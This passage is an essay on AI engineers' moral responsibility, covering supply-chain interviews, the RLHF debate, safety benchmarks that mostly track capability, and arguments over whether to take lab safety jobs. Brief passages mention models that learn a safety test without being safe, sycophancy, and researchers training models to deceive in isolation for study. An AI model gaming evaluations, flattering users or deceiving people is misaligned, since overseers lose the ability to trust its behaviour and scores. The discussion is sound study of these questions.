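An engineer who adapts a model to one customer's needs is no longer doing "general purpose" work. If the customer wants to monitor warehouse staff, the engineer can ask what will happen to people who take a break. The customer is still responsible for how it treats its staff, and a secretive customer may not answer his questions. Turner's complaint about the Pentagon contract was partly that Google wouldn't be told what its AI was doing. But if an engineer knows that he won't find out, that is relevant to whether he should do the work.

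Reed and colleagues describe how this knowledge is split among companies. Developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but not how people will use them, while users know their own plans but may never hear about the failures. Since no single company has all of this knowledge, they suggest that regulators consider each one's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. They are writing about law and would keep the main responsibility with the regulated business that uses the AI. The same four factors make moral sense for individuals, and they don't support a rule that responsibility begins with use, because people may contribute to a risk or learn of it long before then.

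### Where engineers place the responsibility

Many people who build AI reason as though responsibility begins somewhere else. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, usually for about an hour each. They included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source software. All but one identified as men.

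The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that someone earlier or later in the chain should deal with it. One engineer built machine-translation demonstrations from parts other people had made. He declined full responsibility for the open-source framework he used, and thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible for biased translations. A technical lead whose company supplied virtual-reality software to the defence industry was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

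An academic who had found a way to improve models' accuracy described its applications as "potentially endless". When the interviewer asked which uses might concern him, he could think only of the general ways people abuse machine learning. A method with endless uses is bound to have some bad ones, but he apparently took its breadth as a reason not to worry.

Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machinery. A customer buys the machinery and turns the pipes into gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. Widder and Nafus report that remarks like these seemed to be meant as statements of fact, not as attempts to escape blame.

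The man who sells pipe-making machines has a point if most of them go to plumbers and he never learns who the other buyers are. His argument is weaker once he learns that one buyer makes guns for a militia, because he can then stop selling to that buyer. The argument is also weaker for a pretraining engineer. Her company makes the pipes as well as the machinery, and a model can do more of the customer's work than a pipe can, since a criminal who gets hold of a pipe still has to know how to make a gun.

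### Modular work and its limits

Widder and Nafus attribute much of this reasoning to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that a programmer can use without understanding how they work inside. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s because it lets people with different skills build systems too large for any of them to understand. But Widder and Nafus think the habit of ignoring the inside of someone else's module can spread to ignoring the people whom the finished system affects. Widder (2023) explains in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* that modular work breaks up the knowledge needed to judge a system. An engineer who doesn't know where the data came from or who will use the result finds it hard to answer ethical questions about either, and therefore hard to feel responsible for answering them.

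Growth makes this worse. One participant knew all of his team's clients but expected to lose track of what they were doing once there were ten thousand. Another said his normal week included no time to think about responsible AI, and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it.

Interviews like these can show how people reason, but not that modularity made them reason that way. Widder and Nafus also mention profit, and some engineers may find it convenient to leave a problem to whoever works on the next module. Still, several participants thought differently about their work when they considered it from outside their jobs. One, who helped build a general-purpose framework, had friends who asked whether AI was killing people with drones, and he told the interviewer, "You can't say it's not true because it is true."

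Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, point out that AI supply chains lack the modularity that would let people isolate and correct a failure. This is compatible with Widder and Nafus's findings, because people can divide their work into modules even when the product doesn't divide as neatly. If a car's brakes fail, a mechanic can usually find the faulty part and its manufacturer. If a hospital's AI gives dangerous advice, the cause could be the training data, the base model, a later adjustment or some combination of these. An engineer whose own part passed its tests therefore can't assume that the system is safe or that any fault must be someone else's.

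The interviews are less informative about frontier labs. Widder and Nafus were mainly interested in engineers separated from the eventual user, often by several organisations, and they contrast this arrangement with that of the biggest companies, which build and deploy their own systems. In a frontier lab, someone down the corridor may be responsible for the next module. A pretraining engineer can ask her colleagues what they plan to do with the base model, whereas a volunteer on an open-source project may never learn who has downloaded it. Ignorance is therefore a weaker excuse for the pretraining engineer. Coxon's early belief that he could leave the strategic questions to other people suggests that the attitude exists at frontier labs too, but doesn't show how common it is.

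Later work offers part of the explanation but not that figure. Ruster's literature review lists four common barriers to responsible AI: the belief that technology is neutral, modular work, organisational culture and lack of power to act. On power, Ruster cites Widder and other colleagues (2023), who found that software engineers could identify a wide range of ethical problems without a checklist. Many did nothing because they needed the money, feared that other employers would blacklist them or depended on their job for a visa. Ruster also cites interviews by Rakova and colleagues (2021), who found that work on responsible AI in large companies often went unrecognised or fell to volunteers.

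An engineer who kept quiet to protect her visa has a better excuse than the claim that research is neutral, but a colleague with savings and three job offers can't use her excuse.

Widder and Nafus suggest several ways to make engineers more responsible for what happens outside their modules. The least disruptive is for successive engineers to record each model's flaws and limits in a document that stays with it. Another is for customers to question their suppliers, as buyers of physical goods already do, about matters such as whether data labellers received a fair wage. The most radical is to give up modular work and build software with the people it is for. They cite a team that created a patient intake form with community health workers in North Carolina, meeting them every week for nineteen months and then every two weeks for another six. It is hard to imagine anyone making a general-purpose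 model that way, since no single group of people will use it.

Some participants had found ways to act without any such reform. One inspected videos that a client had sent for a project to track garment workers, and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. Nobody on her team wanted the job, and they gave it a low priority until the client went away. Refusing would have been more honest, but she had at least looked at the data.

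Another participant's team supplied face detection tools, which determine whether a picture contains a face. They removed the parts that would have made it too easy to identify whose face it was. The participant knew that other people could still train a model to do that, but they would have to do the work themselves.

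## Whether a safety job excuses work that also advances capabilities

Suppose the pretraining engineer, worried about the next model, moves to her lab's safety team and develops a way to make models follow instructions more reliably. When her friend asks how she can go on working there, she now answers that she works on safety, which sounds much better than saying that others decide on deployment. But a model that follows instructions is also easier to sell, and her method may help the lab build its next model sooner.

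### Two defences in one answer

A researcher who says "I work on safety" may be appealing to her role, meaning that the lab gave her the job of reducing danger and she is doing it. She may instead mean that her work prevents more harm than it causes. This second defence appeals to results and doesn't depend on her job title, so an academic who published the same method could use it too.

People easily confuse having a safety job with reducing harm, because someone hired to make a thing safer usually succeeds. But suppose a safety officer at a fireworks factory invents a fuse so reliable that the factory sells five times as many fireworks. She has done her job well, but fewer people will get burned only if each firework is now less than a fifth as likely to burn someone.

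To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the engineer's method makes models behave better and so lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 10 in 100,000. It also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, and each day of preparation the world loses raises that chance by 2 in 100,000.

| How much her work speeds up development | Risk removed (per 100,000) | Risk added (per 100,000) | Net effect (per 100,000) |
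|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | 2 | 8 lower |
| 5 days | 10 | 10 | No change |
| 10 days | 10 | 20 | 10 higher |

The safety researcher has the same job and removes the same amount of risk in every row. An infrastructure engineer who makes training runs easier to monitor might also remove 10 units of risk while speeding up the lab by only a day. Judged by results, he would have a better defence than a safety researcher whose method sped it up by ten days.

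Nobody knows the real figures, and people disagree especially about how much harm a lost day does. Some think that slowing down now would lead to faster and more abrupt change later, so losing a day would do little harm or might even help. Others hope governments will use the time to write rules, so they want as much of it as possible. Two people could therefore agree about everything she does at work and still disagree about whether she should do it.

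### How safety work speeds up development

Safety work advances capabilities most directly by making models more useful. Customers want a model that does what they ask, and the money they pay helps train the next one. Techniques for inspecting a model can also show engineers how to improve it. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the labs, makes this point in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. He adds that research on a model's dangerous abilities can inspire colleagues who hear about it to develop new ones.

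Safety evaluations can also become training targets. A safety team that writes a hard test of whether a model can break into a network also gives the training team a precise measure of progress at programming. If the lab trains its models to do well on a safety test, a better score may show only that the models have learned the test.

Safety work also reassures people. A careful report that a model is safe enough can persuade a hesitant executive to release it, and Remmelt argues that looking serious about safety helps labs recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Reassurance is a problem when it makes people feel safer than the tests justify, but not when the evidence supports it, since people should be able to use a safe model. Safety tests can also stop a release, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

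People can also defend capabilities work as safety work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the strongest argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defences against other AI, but he warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). His argument may be right, but it would let almost anyone at a lab claim to work on safety, including the engineer in her old pretraining job, so her friend could learn very little from that claim.

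### Christiano and reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known example of safety research that helped to sell AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, hoping it would be a first step towards supervising systems whose actions people can't easily judge. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

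In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended that research. He thought it was hard to make progress on more difficult alignment problems without first putting basic solutions into practice. Researchers could learn where RLHF fails by building it, and many of the more ambitious proposals use the same techniques. He also expected most of the effective safety work to happen when AI systems were close to being dangerous, so he wanted researchers to have experience with such systems.

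He considered the objection that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. He replied that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. He also argued that if researchers had held back, the public would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced more sudden progress. He offered what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

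He answered the worry that RLHF hides a model's faults without fixing them by saying that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that it makes realistic examples of those faults easier to produce and study. He accepted that it would be a powerful objection if the whole approach could never work, but he didn't think anyone had shown this.

Christiano's main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka thought RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal between the two. He added that ChatGPT was easy for the public to use, and that people hadn't realised how good such models already were. He thought a version trained on good example dialogues instead of RLHF would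 have had much the same effect.

Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for its aggressive replies in early 2023, counted against this. He took it as an example of what the next best training method produces, and he judged it unfit to sell. The chatbot is useful evidence if he was right about how Microsoft trained it, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about that.

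The two came closer when they gave numbers for the effects they were debating. Habryka had estimated that ChatGPT caused about ten billion dollars of additional investment in AI. Christiano thought this far too high until he learned that Habryka was counting 200 to 500 billion dollars of total investment, including spending inside large companies. He then agreed that an increase of 2 to 5 per cent was plausible. He guessed that cancelling the release of ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so on his figures RLHF alone brought powerful AI at least four weeks closer.

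A gap that size could easily reverse the result of a calculation like the one in the table. Both estimates were guesses by well-informed people who had argued about the subject for years, and an ordinary safety researcher is unlikely to estimate the effect of her own work any better.

If others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argues, then his work did less good as well as less harm. He partly recognised this. The argument against his work's impact that he found most compelling was that the methods meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on the models of the time, so researchers could have worked on something else while others built RLHF. He can still reply that people who develop a technique learn things about it that they can use in later safety work.

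Even the defender of the most famous case, RLHF, justified it by its results and not by his role. He never claimed that it was good because it counted as alignment research. He rejected "a vague association" between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment, and asked researchers to show that their work addressed an important failure.

### What safety benchmarks measure

A safety researcher whose defence depends on results needs a way to measure them. Labs often use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress, whether or not anyone means to mislead.

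To give each model a capabilities score, they put its results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning on a common scale, then found the single combination of results that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical, zero that they are unrelated, and a negative figure that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

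| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on overseeing advanced AI | 77.7% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoiding bias when a question lacks the facts to answer it | −37.3% |
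| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, two of the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average, so the first four benchmarks look much like additional capability tests. Models seem to get better at recognising what is ethical as they become more capable, but that doesn't mean they behave better. Ren and colleagues suggested this distinction between knowledge and behaviour, but warned against trusting it without measuring.

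The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy in chat models because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent. A lab using the Brier score could therefore report better "calibration" when its model has only become more accurate.

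These correlations don't show that safety research speeds up capabilities, because more capable models will score higher on an ethics test even if the safety team hasn't worked on them. The findings bear mainly on the other part of the engineer's calculation, how much risk she removes. If her lab's next model would have scored higher on TruthfulQA without her, the higher score isn't evidence that she reduced risk. She is more likely to make a difference by working on a problem like sycophancy, which got worse as models became more capable.

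Later studies found that the problem goes beyond capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks supposedly measuring the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy scores on one widely used bias test correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. That accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

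*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines tests of AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A model that always answered "unsafe" would get a headline score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models tested. Models with more general knowledge tended to score higher on measures that gave credit for spotting unsafe records, but they correctly passed barely more of the harmless ones.

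Wang and colleagues also used AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The safest of the 18 models on this test was the small Llama 3.1 8B, which was also the worst at recognising harmless records. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish refusing a harmful task from attempting it and failing, so a weak model can look safe because it is incompetent. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may rank differently, but the score would still have this ambiguity.

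### The case for staying away

A researcher has to decide whether to take a safety job even if she can't measure her results well. Remmelt thinks she should refuse. He argues that safety work can help labs build and sell models, and that safety researchers can't catch up while other engineers keep making the systems more complex and connecting them to more of the world. He also warns that managers under competitive pressure can order staff to do research they never agreed to do. He thinks long hours among well-paid colleagues make it harder to see the danger clearly.

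The career advice group 80,000 Hours replied to Remmelt that safety research at a lab isn't harmful on balance, and that a lab job, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers. One of the group's articles, which Remmelt quotes, calls the distinction between capabilities and safety research "extremely fuzzy" and says that whether a job is good varies by person and role.

Remmelt's most practical complaint was about how people would use the group's advice. Its job board included posts in product engineering and IT support at the labs, and readers could click through to apply without seeing any of the warnings. The group removed one listing he had flagged, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement. His criticism seems fair whatever one thinks of the labs, because an organisation that recommends jobs case by case has to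 do so on the page where people apply.

The most prominent call to leave came on 8 October 2026 from Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addresses the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. Bengio wrote that he had once fallen into motivated reasoning himself, believing what let him keep doing work he loved. He had told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a solution in time. This reasoning is close to the builder's claim, although no employer was telling him to make it.

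Bengio granted that people who stay at the companies have real reasons, chiefly access to far more information and resources than the public has, and he didn't condemn them. But he thought safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that a company must build advanced AI before China or a less moral competitor does, because he saw no country or company prepared to build it safely.

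He had founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that won't scheme against people, and the Canadian and German governments had just committed more than 200 million dollars to it. The letter was therefore partly a recruiting appeal. That doesn't make it wrong, but its argument is stronger for a researcher whom LawZero would hire than for one whose only alternative is to stop working on AI. His own project also has to pass the test he sets the labs, since a method for building safe AI could make AI more useful too.

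### Access, influence and "better me than someone else"

People who stay can argue that a researcher inside a lab can study the strongest models before anyone else, with more computing power and with colleagues who know how the models were made. This is a good argument for research that nobody could do elsewhere, such as testing an unreleased model. It is weaker if she could do the work on a public model, or if the lab would keep her findings secret from others who need them.

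Access also no longer requires a job at the lab. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, the nonprofit evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that he doubts the public will demand restraint while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building. METR now has staff inside Anthropic, though only by invitation. An outside assessor may learn less than an employee but doesn't depend on the lab for promotion.

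Carlsmith's move to Anthropic shows the argument from access at its strongest. He went to help design Claude's character, which hardly anyone outside the company can do. If a model's character affects how it behaves when nobody is checking, a small improvement could matter in millions of conversations, and even more if later models inherit it. But a pleasant and dependable character also attracts customers. He needs to weigh that too, and his reasons wouldn't automatically justify the job of a colleague whose work anyone could do from a university.

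Insiders also hope to influence their employer. One commenter on Remmelt's post argued that an organisation's beliefs change as its members persuade one another, so a lab that loses its worried staff will worry less. The same commenter would even recommend capabilities jobs, because colleagues can dismiss warnings from the safety team more easily than those from a worried engineer. Some evidence suggests that staff can affect decisions. William Saunders, for example, credits OpenAI with promising not to release models in its most severe risk category after he and several colleagues argued for it.

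Habryka is suspicious of this reasoning when a whole company adopts it. In a passage quoted in the EA Forum copy of Remmelt's post, he described Anthropic's plan as basically to do a lot of capabilities research to have "a seat at the table" when AI becomes really dangerous. The danger in any such plan is that the harm comes before the benefit. A company or researcher that builds stronger models to gain influence should be able to name something the influence has achieved and say when it should achieve more.

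Leaving can also bring influence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, describe a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon resigned, though they add that calls for a slowdown from the companies' own chief executives fuelled it. Few resignations will get that response, and later ones will probably get less attention than the first. But a researcher who has stayed for years without changing anything gives up little influence by leaving.

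A related argument is that insiders can raise the alarm in an emergency. The commenter thought nobody had blown the whistle yet because current models weren't dangerous enough, and expected people to give up their jobs when the danger was near. Remmelt answered that waiting until then would leave almost no margin for safety. A junior researcher may also never see the decisive evidence, and if she does, she may get only one chance to use it. Anyone who stays for this reason should decide beforehand what she would report and to whom, because otherwise she can always find a reason to wait longer.

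Benton says many of his former colleagues feel trapped, because they expect less conscientious people to replace them if they stop but fear they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The commenter was blunter about replacement, predicting that whoever took the job instead would be less skilled and less motivated towards safety.

"Better me than someone else" is a stronger argument than "someone else would do it anyway", because a researcher who makes it claims that her taking the job improves the outcome. But that depends on what she is better at. If she is twice as good as her replacement at making models useful but only slightly better at making them safe, and faster progress is dangerous, her skill is a reason for her to decline, even though it is also a reason for the lab to hire her. The argument also depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Where talented people are scarce,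 the lab may hire her in addition to everyone it would otherwise have hired, so her work adds to theirs.

In the discussion of *Safety researchers should take public stance*, an Anthropic employee who works on capabilities says the work is probably good on balance because it gives Anthropic more influence, but counts accelerating AI development as a cost. The employee would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same way, but thinks people there won't cooperate whatever anyone else does.

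This position is reasonable for one person but bad if everybody holds it. If people at five labs would all quit provided the others did, but none believes the others would, they will all keep working. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement that more than a thousand lab employees signed, gives them some reason to revise that belief. The signers describe the pressure on each company not to slow down alone and ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down together. Signing a statement is much easier than giving up a job, so it doesn't show how many would quit, but it does show that the worry isn't confined to one company.

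Hardly any of these arguments depends on having a role. The appeals to access, influence and being better than one's replacement are all claims about results, and they could also justify a cleaner's work at the lab if the cleaner persuaded the chief executive to delay a release. Bengio's and Remmelt's objections are mostly about results too. Remmelt comes closest to an argument about roles when he warns that a manager can change what a safety researcher works on. If the lab can reassign her to meet a product deadline next month, "my role is safety" describes only her current assignment, and she has to reconsider whether her role excuses her work when that assignment changes.

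### What a safety role adds

A safety role matters morally mainly because other people rely on it. The product engineer leaves testing for dangerous abilities to the evaluators, and the chief executive may leave the details to them too. If a safety researcher notices that a test is failing and keeps quiet, the engineer and the executive will go on believing that somebody has checked. A colleague on another team who noticed the same thing should also speak up, but his silence would mislead fewer people.

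So the role gives her stronger duties than she would otherwise have. She should report what she finds to people who can act on it, including findings that embarrass her own team. She should explain how little a good score may mean, especially when the benchmark mostly tracks capability. If an executive cites her work to justify a release that it doesn't support, she should object, and if he ignores her, she should take it further than another employee would have to. She should also keep track of how the lab uses her methods, because nobody is better placed to notice when a safety technique has become mainly a way to sell the product.

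The role may also bring some permissions. Christiano recommends deliberately creating small examples of dangerous behaviour to study them, which could mean training a model to deceive people. Someone who did this at home on a computer connected to the internet would be reckless. A safety researcher may do it if her lab isolates the model and other people check the arrangement. But those precautions make the work permissible, so an outsider with equally good ones could do it too.

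Other permissions depend more directly on the position. A researcher does nothing wrong by breaking into the lab's computers if the lab has authorised her to, whereas a stranger who broke in to help would have no such consent. She may also keep a weakness secret while colleagues repair it, since publishing it would help criminals. If her job includes briefing an outside evaluator, she may share confidential findings that another employee should keep to himself, although the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed shows why she should get the limits in writing. These permissions have limits, since the lab can't consent to an attack on Hugging Face's network, and she shouldn't keep a weakness secret once nobody is seriously trying to repair it.

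Being on the safety team doesn't permit a researcher to speed up the development of dangerous systems. The title the lab gives her doesn't change how much her work speeds up development or who would suffer from it. The title does give the lab credibility with people who are deciding whether to trust it, and she has some control over that. If a recruiter tells a worried candidate that the safety team has the danger under control, and the researcher knows that it doesn't, she should tell the candidate.
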